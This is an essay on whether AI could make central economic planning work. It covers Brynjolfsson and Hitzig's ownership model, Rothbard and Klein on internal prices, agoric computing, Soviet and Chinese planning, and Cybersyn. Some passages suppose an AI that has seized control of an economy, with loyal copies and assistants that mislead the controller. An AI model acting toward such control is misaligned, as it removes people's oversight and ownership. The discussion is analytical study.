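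If AI can capture much of what local people know, it will change who has power as well as how much the economy produces. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler who improves a product and a retailer who learns what her customers want. Their revenue is the square root of their two efforts multiplied together, and an effort of *L* costs whoever makes it *L*²/2.

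At first, each has information that the other needs, no contract can specify how hard they should work, and they split the revenue equally. Each bears the whole cost of any extra effort but gets only half of the revenue it brings in, so both hold back, choosing an effort of 1/4. Revenue is 1/4. After subtracting the cost of effort, each gains 3/32, for a total of 3/16.

Then sensors and predictive software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knew. He can now specify the best level of effort, 1/2 for each of them, and pay her just enough to cover her costs. Revenue doubles to 1/2, and the total gain rises by a third to 1/4, all of which goes to the wholesaler. He could give the retailer her old 3/32 and still be better off than before, but she can no longer make him do so.

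### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each café's building and ovens would count as one physical asset. The three first agree on who will own each asset. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as a manager's study of her neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add across all the orders in which the three could join.

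In a third of the possible orders, a manager joins last and adds her investment to the full group. In a sixth, she joins second, right after headquarters. In the other half, she adds only what she would earn alone, because the model does not let managers work together without headquarters.

Let *r* be the extra output from a little more investment when a manager works with headquarters and one café. Two other numbers then settle the comparison. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more productive an investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. The manager's autonomy, α, is the fraction of *r* that she could achieve with her own café and no headquarters. Leaving out what she gets from the full group, which is the same either way, her reward for a little more investment is

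λ*r*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and *r*/6 + α*r*/2 if she owns hers.

The first of these amounts is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So above this threshold everyone invests more under central ownership, and the business produces a larger surplus. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, which means joint direction has to make investments at least 60 per cent more productive. Central ownership may still be better below the threshold if headquarters' investments matter enough.

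The result reverses if headquarters cannot acquire the managers' knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without the manager who knows its customers. Headquarters and one manager can then do nothing with the other café, even if headquarters owns it, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership would take away each manager's ability to earn alone and give headquarters no extra reason to invest. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as Hayek's argument in mathematical form. They argue that AI weakens it by making the knowledge transferable.

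Even transferable knowledge is useless to a headquarters that cannot process it all. If there are *N* identical managers and headquarters can handle only *K* of their assets, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 managers and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 50 assets needs a λ above about 2.41. If better AI lets it handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.20. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is raising this capacity quickly. By 2025, models could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more in databases. By some estimates, conscious human reasoning runs at a rate as low as 60 bits a second.

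The formula assumes that λ is the same regardless of which assets headquarters combines or how many. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that this is a strong assumption. A café may gain a lot from coordinating with its bakery but nothing from coordinating with a copper mine.

The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to execute the plan, not to make one. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. These changes fit the model, but they began long before modern AI and could have other causes, such as cheaper goods in larger shops.

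### Reasons for local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also explain why some decisions might stay local even if AIs made all of them. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. Contracts between machines would be incomplete, like those between people, so a local AI might need authority to deal with unforeseen events. Humans might also keep some decisions, because the law may require human control, for example through professional licences, or because people may prefer a human judge or therapist.

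Most of these would do little to prevent control by a single AI, since a copy of the AI on Mars could make its own decisions and still serve the same aims. Laws protect local decisions only while someone other than the AI can enforce them.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that AI can also move knowledge away from headquarters. The headquarters of a franchise chain holds much of the chain's tacit knowledge of marketing and supply, while many local routines are already in a manual. A restaurant owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment on innovation in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also expects AI to spread widely, since 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

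Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre, but think central control will still prevail where the gains from coordination are large. Goldfarb replies that platforms such as Shopify can provide many of those gains while thousands of sellers continue to make their own decisions. His argument depends on many people having access to competing AIs. It is a reason to doubt that a single controller will arise, but it doesn't show any limit on what one could learn if it did.

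### From a café chain to a whole economy

Goldfarb also has "quibbles with the leap" from the model to conclusions about Hayek and command economies. His doubt is justified because the model takes for granted most of what Mises and Hayek were arguing about. It assumes that the value of the cafés' surplus is known. A real chain can calculate that surplus because it buys coffee, ovens and floor space from other owners at market prices. The model contains no such purchases, so its results would be the same without those prices.

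Ownership matters in the model only because it affects how much people invest. Once they have invested, the full group uses the cafés equally well whoever owns them. This is a sensible way to study managers who care about their own incomes. But if the managers were copies of one AI and shared its aims, they wouldn't need rewards to make an effort. The model would then offer no case for local ownership and a much weaker case for central ownership.

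The model also treats α as a fixed number, but what a manager can earn alone depends on having suppliers and customers who are independent of headquarters. In an economy where the controller owns everything except one café, the café's owner has to buy her flour from the controller and sell coffee to people whose incomes the controller pays. Her α is close to zero, so by the formula she should hand over the café for even a very small gain from coordination. Every takeover reduces the autonomy of the remaining owners, and so makes the next takeover look more efficient.

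### Power over the knowledge

Even an AI that knew enough to run an economy could run it badly for most people. In his 2023 Project Syndicate essay, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu supposes that AI could do all the data collection and computation that markets do, which he calls "a very big if". He would still object to central planning because it concentrates power. He also thinks "AI socialism" answers only a superficial version of Hayek's argument, because Hayek cared about adapting to change, and therefore about how information is created as much as how it is used.

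Acemoglu's deeper objection is that markets themselves may centralise knowledge. In 2023, Google and Microsoft led the development of AI, and both were in the business of centralising information. Language models might by their nature require a lot of centralisation, and a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Hayek's followers have long used his argument to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu concludes that anyone who wants decentralisation in the age of AI may have to embrace regulation. The leading companies have changed since he wrote, but his argument doesn't depend on which companies lead.

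APG's reply to Sandbu defends markets but reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that a dominant AI company allied with the government would lead back to something like central planning, so it argues that governments should prevent any one company from dominating AI.

### Several AIs or only one

If regulators did keep several AIs in competition, central planning might become harder. Robson and Tosi argue that a planning AI would have to model how the other AIs behave, including how each models all the others. They think this would be impossible unless nearly everyone let their AIs share information. This is a serious objection to a government planning by AI while companies use their own AIs. It doesn't apply if there is only one AI, because that AI could ask its copies what they were about to do.

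Part of the problem might return if people in a consumer-led economy had personal AI assistants to deal with the controller on their behalf. An assistant loyal to its owner would mislead the controller whenever honesty would be against the owner's interests. The controller could prevent this by refusing to supply the computers that such assistants need, but people would then have to rely on the controller's own AI for advice on how to deal with the controller.

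Even without other AIs, the controller's predictions would influence the people they were about. Suppose that a town buys 500 loaves a day plus half the number that the controller publicly predicts, because a high forecast makes people fear a shortage. If the controller predicts 800, they will buy 900. If it predicts 1,000, they will buy 1,000, so a forecast can remain correct after everyone has heard it. The controller can find that forecast without reading anyone's mind, but it has to know how strongly people react, which it may be able to learn only by publishing forecasts and counting the loaves sold.

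## Would a single owner still need prices inside its own operations?

A controller that knew everything about its factories would still have to decide how much of one factory's output another should get. A mill that sells steel to a carmaker charges a price, but if one company owns both, the mill delivers the steel without a sale. Large companies make such deliveries every day and still keep accounts. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, argued that an owner of everything could not do the same, because companies take the figures in their internal accounts from outside markets.

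### The Jones Company

In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard gives the example of the Jones Manufacturing Company, which makes a capital good in one plant and uses it in another. The first plant spends 100 ounces of gold, the money in his example. The second spends another 15 on labour and land, and the company sells the final product for 140. Jones has made a profit of 25 ounces but can't yet tell which plant earned it.

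Suppose other firms sell the same capital good for 103 ounces. Then the first plant has earned 3 per cent, and the second has earned 22 ounces on inputs worth 118, or about 19 per cent. (Rothbard gives 29 per cent, apparently by mistake.) Each stage takes a year, and investments elsewhere return about 5 per cent a year, so the first plant is doing badly. Jones might do better to close it and buy the capital good from another firm.

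If nobody else made the capital good, Jones would have no such figure. Any price Jones made up would be "only an arbitrary symbol", and Jones could not tell which plant should get more resources. Rothbard concluded that no firm in a free market could become both the only maker and the only user of a capital good, because its losses would stop it. One firm that owned everything would have no outside prices. In his view, socialist planners cannot calculate because there is only one owner, and a private company that owned everything would have the same problem. But a state can ignore the losses that would stop a company, and so could an AI that had seized control.

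If only one market is missing, Jones's position is less hopeless than Rothbard claimed. Suppose its engineers could spend 4 more ounces in the first plant on a better machine that would save 6 ounces in labour costs in the second. They can see that the change is worth making without a price for the machine. Jones knows what its inputs cost and what its customers pay, so it can compare one whole production method with another. A single controller would have no market prices for the inputs either, so it would have to extend the calculation to every stage of production, from the mine to the shop.

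Rothbard thought the number of missing markets mattered. Like Mises, he accepted that planners in one socialist country could get some help from foreign prices. In a passage quoted in *The Forgotten Contribution* (2004), he called the waste in such a country negligible compared with that of a socialist world state.

### What one division should charge another

Klein's *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996) connected Rothbard's argument to how companies set transfer prices, the prices one division charges another. If there is an outside market, a company can use the market price. Otherwise it usually adds a markup to the cost of production or lets the two divisions bargain.

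A company might have a foundry and a pump division. One more casting costs the foundry $60 in metal and labour. The accountants add $30 for the casting's share of building costs and a 10 per cent markup, which brings the internal price to $99. The pump division can sell a pump for $150 and has $70 of other costs, so it will pay at most $80 for a casting. It refuses to pay $99, and the company loses a sale that would have added $20 to its profit.

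If other firms buy and sell the same casting for $75, the company can use that price internally, and the pump division will make the pump. If the outside price is $90, the pump division will rightly refuse, because the foundry can sell the casting to another firm and earn $30 on it instead of $20. The company can use the outside price to see what it could get for the casting elsewhere, which its own cost records don't show.

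Klein notes that for Rothbard an outside market with a single other producer would be enough, whereas the economist Jack Hirshleifer had required a perfectly competitive one. Klein is more moderate than Rothbard in places, saying that a substitute price contains less information than a market price and that the difficulties grow as more outside markets disappear. On this view, companies that can use market prices internally should do better in the long run than companies that can't. He found little research on whether they do.

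He also points out that innovative firms are more likely to use parts that nobody else makes, so they should have the most trouble with their internal accounts. Some of these firms prosper, which makes it hard to believe that one missing market would ruin a firm.

Klein distinguishes this problem from agency cost. Even if every manager worked as hard as possible and obeyed every order, head office would still need to know which orders to give. An AI whose copies all shared its aims would therefore have solved only the agency problem.

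Hirshleifer's rule for a company with no outside market to consult is that the selling division should charge what it costs to make one more unit, which is $60 for the casting. The pump division would then buy it and the company would earn its $20. The rule is harder to apply when the foundry is at full capacity, because another casting for pumps then means one fewer for something else, and the charge has to include the value of what the company gives up. If the metal and labour also come from the same owner, even the $60 is an internal figure.

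### Walmart and Mrs. Fields

Walmart is the favourite example among people who think planning works. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, it began linking all its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had Retail Link, a system that automatically wrote each store's orders for new stock and shared live sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would sell and how much of it.

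This is good evidence that a company can distribute goods across a continent by instruction, without its stores bidding against one another. But Retail Link replaces only the trade inside Walmart, and headquarters still depends on the prices that manufacturers charge and customers pay. If a fan costs Walmart $18 and sells for $25 in Phoenix and $15 in Seattle, headquarters knows from those prices to send fans to Phoenix and stop buying them for Seattle.

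The Mrs. Fields system controlled its shops even more closely. The Los Angeles Times' 1987 profile *Mrs. Fields* describes a company with more than 500 cookie shops in six countries, whose computers set hourly sales goals and compared sales with the same day a year before. Debbi Fields, the founder, refused to franchise. Her company also owned a nut-processing plant in Hawaii that bought 8 to 10 per cent of the world's macadamia crop, which was in short supply that year. The company could use software to schedule a shop's baking, but it still had to buy its nuts from growers who could sell to somebody else.

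It also had to satisfy outside investors, who could judge it by whether it repaid them and take it over when it didn't. In 1993, as the same newspaper reported in *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies*, the company gave its lenders nearly 80 per cent of its ownership in exchange for $46 million in debt relief, and Fields stepped down as chief executive. The newspaper blamed heavy debt and a recession, so this isn't evidence that the software planned badly. A single controller would have no lenders to judge it or take it over.

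The company later turned to franchising and found that it could keep much of its central planning and still have separate owners. The magazine Success explained that a franchise owner has more reason to make a shop work, while the central software would maintain the quality control Fields had feared losing. Mrs. Fields now lists 250 franchised shops.

### Sears

Sears, once a leading American department store chain, tried the opposite in 2008, when its chairman, the hedge-fund investor Eddie Lampert, split it into more than 30 units. Each had its own president, board and profit statement. Verso Books' *Failing to Plan*, which argues for planning, says the number later reached 40 and that even human resources and IT had to operate as separate businesses. Lampert's reason was close to Hayek's. He told *Businessweek*, as quoted in HCAMag's *Sears of war*, that decentralised structures work better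 because "they produce better information over time".

The units at Sears fought one another. *Sears*, a post on a Harvard website, reports that the appliance unit gave Kenmore, the company's own brand, worse floor space than outside brands that offered the unit a lower price. This doesn't clearly support either side. The appliance unit was using outside prices, as Rothbard and Klein would recommend, but those prices did not include what Kenmore's reputation was worth to the rest of Sears. If a customer comes in for a Kenmore washing machine and also buys a coat, the clothing unit benefits from a display that the appliance unit paid for.

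Kimes (2013), in *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles*, reported that Sears's annual sales had fallen from $49.1 billion to $39.9 billion and its shares by 64 per cent since Lampert took over in 2005. But he created the competing units three years after the takeover, and the period included a severe recession, so these figures don't show how much damage the internal competition did.

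The arrangement at Sears also wasn't much of a market. In the opening of Kimes's article, which Value Investing World reproduces, the units' presidents went one at a time each year to a conference room to ask Lampert, who appeared on a screen, for money. A president who thought Lampert was wrong could not raise the money from another investor. Sears shows that internal competition can hurt a company whose parts depend on one another, but not that separate owners would have failed in the same way.

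All of these companies bought and sold in outside markets, so none of them is a test of Rothbard's prediction about a single owner, a case that has so far been studied only in theory.

### Splitting one plan among many factories

The best reply to Rothbard is that a controller with a definite objective can calculate what a tonne of copper is worth to its plan. Linear programming produces these values, called shadow prices, without any trade. In 1960 the American mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe showed that a method called decomposition lets each factory solve its own part of the problem, so a planner doesn't have to put every factory's details into one program.

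In the copper example from the beginning, there are 100 tonnes to share out. A tonne is worth $14,000 in motors (up to 80 tonnes), $13,000 in valves (up to 20) and $9,000 in ordinary pipe (up to 40), but only the factory managers know these values.

1. The planner announces that copper is free and asks each factory for its best plan. The motor factory reports 80 tonnes and a value of $1,120,000. The pipe factory reports 60 tonnes and $620,000.
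2. The planner looks for the best mixture of these plans that needs only 100 tonnes. That is the whole motor plan and a third of the pipe plan, worth about $1,327,000. In this mixture another tonne would add about $10,333, so the planner announces that as the price of copper.
3. The motor factory's plan doesn't change. The pipe factory finds that copper is now too expensive for ordinary pipe and reports a second plan, for 20 tonnes of copper worth $260,000 in valves.
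4. The planner puts this together with the motor plan. They use exactly 100 tonnes and are worth $1,380,000. Neither factory can suggest anything better, so the planner stops.

The planner reaches the same result as the market, though it received only a quantity and a value for each plan. Much of the factories' knowledge can therefore stay in the factories, which answers part of Hayek's argument as well as Rothbard's.

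Decomposition works well when the factories share only a few scarce inputs. If they all compete for thousands of kinds of labour and materials, the planner's part of the problem becomes very large, and the last improvements can take many rounds. The final plan is guaranteed to be the best one only under the assumptions of linear programming, which don't hold for all-or-nothing choices such as whether to build a steel mill.

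Rothbard dismissed all such mathematics because he thought the equations described an imaginary economy in which everyone already knew the future, so nobody needed to calculate profits. He was too quick to do so, since a planner can repeat the four steps whenever a mine floods or a factory finds a new method. But the value of a machine that will last 30 years depends on a guess about those years. In a market, people who disagree about that guess can bid against one another, whereas a single controller would plan using its own forecast.

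### Auctions inside a computer

A controller could also let its parts trade. In 1988 Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed agoric computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In *Markets and Computation* they describe programs that buy processor time and memory from one another and charge for their services. They thought computers were becoming too complicated for one set of central rules to allocate their resources well.

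Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, sets out the rules. Programs bid for processor time in an auction, and a bid can rise automatically until it wins. Programs pay rent for memory. A program useful to others gets money from them to pay its rent, and one that nobody will pay for has to leave memory.

Prices then help each program make its own choices. Suppose a program has calculated an answer that others request ten times an hour, and recalculating it would cost 2 cents each time. The program should store the answer if storage costs less than 20 cents an hour. If memory becomes scarce and the price of storage rises to 25 cents an hour, it should delete the answer and recalculate it for each request. Like Hayek's users of tin, the program can respond to the shortage without information about its cause.

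Trade uses resources even inside a computer. Miller and Drexler expected that, for very small tasks, the accounting would use more resources than it saved, so they thought programs would group together into something like firms. They also mention Terry Stanley's suggestion that a system could run without accounts during the day and use idle time at night to work out what it should have done.

Miller and Drexler designed agoric computing mainly for networks with many human owners, whose payments would give the programs something to compete for. But they also considered a machine whose only user is its owner. The money then "simply circulates inside the system", where they hoped it would still provide useful information. It could, because a program may have better information than any central scheduler about how much it would gain from more memory, and its bid conveys this.

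But the bids also depend on how much money each program has. Suppose a program that designs medicines and one that designs advertisements bid for the same hour of processor time. If the owner gives the first 100 credits and the second 300, the second may win because it can bid more. The medicine program could earn a larger budget if it sold its work to patients. If the owner is the only buyer, the owner decides what the work is worth and therefore how much the program can bid next time.

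Klein thinks Mises cared less about whether managers would work hard than about the investors who decide which businesses to start, expand or close. Mises wrote that nobody can "play speculation and investment". An AI could imitate investors by giving a thousand programs different forecasts and separate budgets, but it would have to choose the budgets, and it could overrule any program whose forecast it thought foolish. Unlike a bankrupt firm, a program that ran out of money would have lost only the AI's own credits, and the AI could give it more.

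### Does a superintelligence need a price?

The Cosmos Institute's essay against AI planning is subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price". Hardly anyone disputes that a controller needs some number for the value of copper, but the Institute argues that a useful number has to come from people who bid under uncertainty and lose their own capital if they are wrong.

It applies this claim to a proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. They would keep prices but have competing AI intermediaries pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver, instead of for hours worked or subscriptions sold. The essay objects that somebody would have to turn "benefit" into criteria a system can measure, and that most people would never inspect the result. The objection is stronger against a single controller, because people couldn't switch to another intermediary as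 they could under that proposal.

The need for personal losses is less clear. Loyal copies don't need the threat of ruin to make them careful, and a controller can cut the budget of any program whose forecasts turn out badly. But it will judge those forecasts by its own objective function. Suppose the controller values motors half as much as before, so that a tonne of copper in a motor is worth $7,000. Decomposition would now send 60 tonnes to the pipe factory and 40 to the motor factory, and the price of copper would be $7,000. Every internal account would balance, but none would show whether people needed the motors.

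An ordinary company that made this mistake would find out when customers offered more for motors or a rival bought the copper. A single controller would have no rivals and, in a custodial economy, no paying customers.

The Cosmos Institute calls the abolition of the price system an irreversible bet by a whole society. "Irreversible" may be too strong if the controller is willing to give property back. But the controller would make that decision, and its own accounts might show no sign that anything had gone wrong.

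## What happened when states replaced markets with plans?

The Soviet Union came closer than any company to being the only owner in an economy. From about 1930 until the late 1980s, its government owned nearly all industry, and officials told each factory what to make and where to send it. Mises had argued in 1920 that such a state could not make rational economic calculations. The Soviet Union still industrialised quickly, but its growth then slowed steadily until the country collapsed in 1991.

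### How officials drew up the plan

Gosplan, the state planning commission, was supposed to prepare each year's plan in roughly this order.

1. The political leaders set priorities, and Gosplan turned them into provisional output targets for the main products.
2. Ministries divided these targets among their factories.
3. Each factory reported the inputs it would need, and usually argued for a lower target.
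4. Gosplan drew up a material balance for each main product, a table of expected supplies on one side and requests on the other.
5. If the requests came to more than the supplies, officials changed one or the other until they matched.
6. Ministries issued the final targets, and each factory got permits to collect its inputs from named suppliers.

Suppose factories requested 110 million tonnes of steel but only 100 million would be available. Gosplan could order another 10 million tonnes, but the steelworks would then need more coal, the mines would need more machines, and the machine builders would need more steel. Gosplan's staff did their calculations by hand and seldom followed these effects through more than a few rounds, so they often told factories to use less steel in each product instead, in this case about 9 per cent less. A factory that couldn't do so missed its target, and its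 customers then ran short too.

This describes the system at its best. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in Stalin's archives, report that officials at every level allocated resources by intuition, precedent and common sense, and that their superiors kept overriding the formal rules. According to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, final plans often came late or not at all, and the plans for different industries contradicted one another. They also describe a study of vehicle requests in 1933 by Lazarev and Gregory (2003), which tested whether economic planning or political favours explained who received vehicles and found that planning did not fit the evidence.

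### Targets and shortages

Officials set most targets in simple units because they could check little else. Factories made window glass too thick when their target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres.

Planners also based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who did well made his own job harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes in most conditions but only 110 every second year, when supplies arrive late. Its target is 100 tonnes, and the manager gets a bonus of 100 roubles for meeting the target plus 2 roubles for each tonne above it. If he makes 120 tonnes in a good year, he earns 140 roubles, but his target rises to 120 and he will miss it half the time. Over five years he can expect about 340 roubles. If he instead raises output by 2 tonnes a year, from 102 to 110, he earns 104 roubles every year, or 520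 in all.

Inspectors did not solve the problem. The army stationed its own agents in weapons factories to check quality, but it needed weapons and could not reject everything. Zhuravskaya and colleagues recount that the agents got better weapons by letting factories overstate how many they had made.

In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why planned economies ran short of goods even while output grew. A private firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, but a state firm expected the government to cover its losses, which Kornai called a soft budget constraint. High prices therefore did little to stop it from asking for more of everything. Shortages also led firms to hoard, which made the shortages worse. If ten factories each need 10 tonnes of steel a month and the steelworks make 100, there is enough for all of them. But if five factories take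 12 tonnes each and store the extra, the other five get only 8 each, and next month they have good reason to hoard too.

Governments found it hard to refuse money to failing projects. Suppose a half-built factory has already cost 100 million roubles, needs 50 million more, and will be worth 70 million when finished. Nobody should have started it, but finishing it now gains 20 million. Managers who expected the government to reason this way could safely understate a project's cost. Gregory and Harrison trace these soft budgets to Stalin's drive to industrialise and his inability to commit himself to financial discipline.

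### Fast growth, then slow

Output nevertheless grew rapidly for decades. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) gives these figures from earlier work by the economist Gur Ofer. Productivity growth here means output growth that extra labour, capital and land do not explain.

| Period | Output (% a year) | Capital (% a year) | Productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
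| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Allen compares the Soviet Union with other countries that were poor in 1928 and finds that only Japan did better up to 1970. He also simulated the 1930s under different policies. With profit-seeking firms and the investment pattern of the 1920s, non-farm businesses would have had capital worth 163 billion roubles in 1939. Putting more steel and machinery back into making steel and machinery raises this to 259 billion. Soft budgets, which let firms run at a loss, raise it to 318 billion because firms hired people who would otherwise have been unemployed. Forcing peasants onto collective farms, the policy that killed the most people, adds only another 26 billion. In Allen's model, central planning helped growth, but Stalin's terror added little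 to it.

More recent research is less favourable to Soviet planning. In 1928, 87 per cent of Soviet workers were in farming but produced only 48 per cent of output. Zhuravskaya and colleagues calculate that moving a tenth of all workers from farms to industry would have raised output by about 34 per cent, if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. A country in that position can grow fast without planning well. Zhuravskaya and colleagues also report that Cheremukhin and colleagues (2017) found productivity 10 per cent below tsarist trends in farming and 7 per cent below them in manufacturing, with overall growth no better than those trends. But these comparisons depend heavily on the method. Korolev (2021), who forecast Russia's path from the growth of other countries, generally found that without the revolution Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was.

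The slowdown is even harder to explain. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, contrasts economists who blame falling productivity with those who blame the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. Martin Weitzman made the second argument in 1970. He estimated that the elasticity of substitution in Soviet industry, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour, was about 0.4. One formula with this elasticity gives output as

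(½*K*^−1.5 + ½*L*^−1.5)^(−2/3),

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Start with both equal to 1. Quadrupling capital raises output by 47 per cent, but quadrupling it again adds only 7 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, and capital and labour still equally important, output would double each time. The productivity figures in the table assume an elasticity of 1, so if Weitzman was right, productivity may never have stalled at all.

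Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, took a similar view of the slowdown, but they also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their econometrics that changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still showed a low elasticity.

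Allen doubts that poor incentives caused the slowdown, because they had been much the same for decades. He blames the leaders' investment decisions. Once spare labour ran out, they spent vast sums on refitting old factories and opening mines and oilfields in Siberia, and put many of their best researchers to work on weapons. If he is right, loyal agents would not have saved the Soviet economy, because the orders themselves were mistaken.

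If planners cannot compare costs, as Mises argued, they will also waste machines and workers by putting many of them in the wrong industries. According to a passage quoted on the blog Nintil, no Soviet study put this inefficiency above 10 per cent. That is far from chaos, but figures based on official output probably miss much of the waste from making goods that nobody wanted.

### China's famine of 1959–61

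Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the Chinese countryside from 1959 to 1961, more than in any other famine in history. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) first examined whether the country had enough food. Grain output per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, but after the government had taken its share, rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories a day. The study estimates that they needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. The lower estimate looks too low for anyone to live on for long, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the average was above even the higher one. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

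The death rate rose most where the land was most productive. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so Meng and colleagues estimated the harvests of 19 provinces from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using a formula based on other years. They found the same pattern across 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in the 1990 census.

They attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each area's delivery in advance, using output figures that were usually at least two years old, and took a larger share from better land. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets fixed deliveries that give everyone about the same amount on average.

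| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest (tonnes) | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | gets 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest totals 336 tonnes, enough for everybody. Region A goes hungry because its harvest fell by more tonnes than Region B's and its delivery did not change. If officials had waited for the harvest and divided it equally, each region would have had 112 tonnes.

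In the real data, provinces had more deaths when their harvests fell further below what officials would have expected. Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid deliveries account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They call this a crude calculation, and it depends on their reconstruction of what the government expected.

Marginal Revolution's *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) praises an earlier version of the research as an applied study of Mises and Hayek. Hayek's part fits well, since officials in Beijing made the decisions, far from the villages where the facts were. The government had also banned private grain trade and private stores and stopped peasants from moving, so hungry people could not buy food from areas that had more or go there.

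But slow information was only part of the trouble. Local leaders lied about harvests, sometimes overstating and sometimes understating them, and a fixed delivery gave them less reason to lie. The purges of 1957 had removed many statisticians. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, Mao dismissed him. Politics seems to have mattered even more in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite a rough calculation by Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2023) that bias against ethnic Ukrainians explains up to 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine.

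### OGAS and Cybersyn

Soviet computer scientists knew that planning was slow. In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed OGAS, a network to connect a centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones. Planners would have received factory data almost as soon as workers entered it. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes how rival ministries fought over control of the network and how the finance minister opposed it. In 1970 the leadership declined to build it in full, and ministries then set up separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. The episode suggests that officials who benefit from hiding information will resist a system that exposes it. It did not test whether computers could plan an economy, because the full network was never built.

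In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile invited Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to help it run the companies it was nationalising. His system, Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. The system warned the factory first and alerted higher officials only if the factory failed to fix the problem in time.

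Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina 2011) describes how officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct the few trucks still running to where supplies were short. The network evidently helped, but the strike ended only after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. The coup of September 1973 ended the project while much of it was still a prototype. Cybersyn was a way to monitor factories and react to emergencies, and officials never used it to calculate a plan for the economy or decide which factories Chile should build.

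### Planning for war

Britain and the United States planned much of their economies during the Second World War, with far better results. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, several times as many as in 1941.

At first, American military buyers could mark orders as urgent, but they soon marked so many that the label meant little. From 1943 the War Production Board instead allocated just steel, copper and aluminium. The army, the navy and other agencies each received a quantity and divided it among their contractors. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so the board could limit the whole weapons programme without planning each part of it.

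Britain's scarcest resource was labour, and the war cabinet divided workers among the armed forces and industries in much the same way. The British government used a kind of price for some foods. From December 1941, all shoppers, rich or poor, received the same monthly allowance of points to spend on tinned goods, and officials raised the points needed for a product that was running out. This was close to Lange's trial and error.

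The planners' objective was unusually easy to define. Nearly everyone agreed on winning the war, and generals could say how many bombers they wanted. Civilians accepted shortages they would have resented in peacetime, and American factories made almost no cars for them from February 1942 until 1945. The planners could also keep using pre-war prices, since the war lasted only a few years. They left most firms in private hands and paid them enough for the owners to make a profit.

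Even so, their plans had familiar faults. Ely Devons, an economist who worked on British aircraft production, recalled in *Planning in Practice* (1950) that officials set targets higher than they expected factories to reach, to make them try harder. Suppliers learned to discount the targets, so no one could be sure how many parts a factory would need. The officials and suppliers all wanted to win the same war, which suggests that a shared aim does not guarantee honest figures.

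### What an AI could and could not fix

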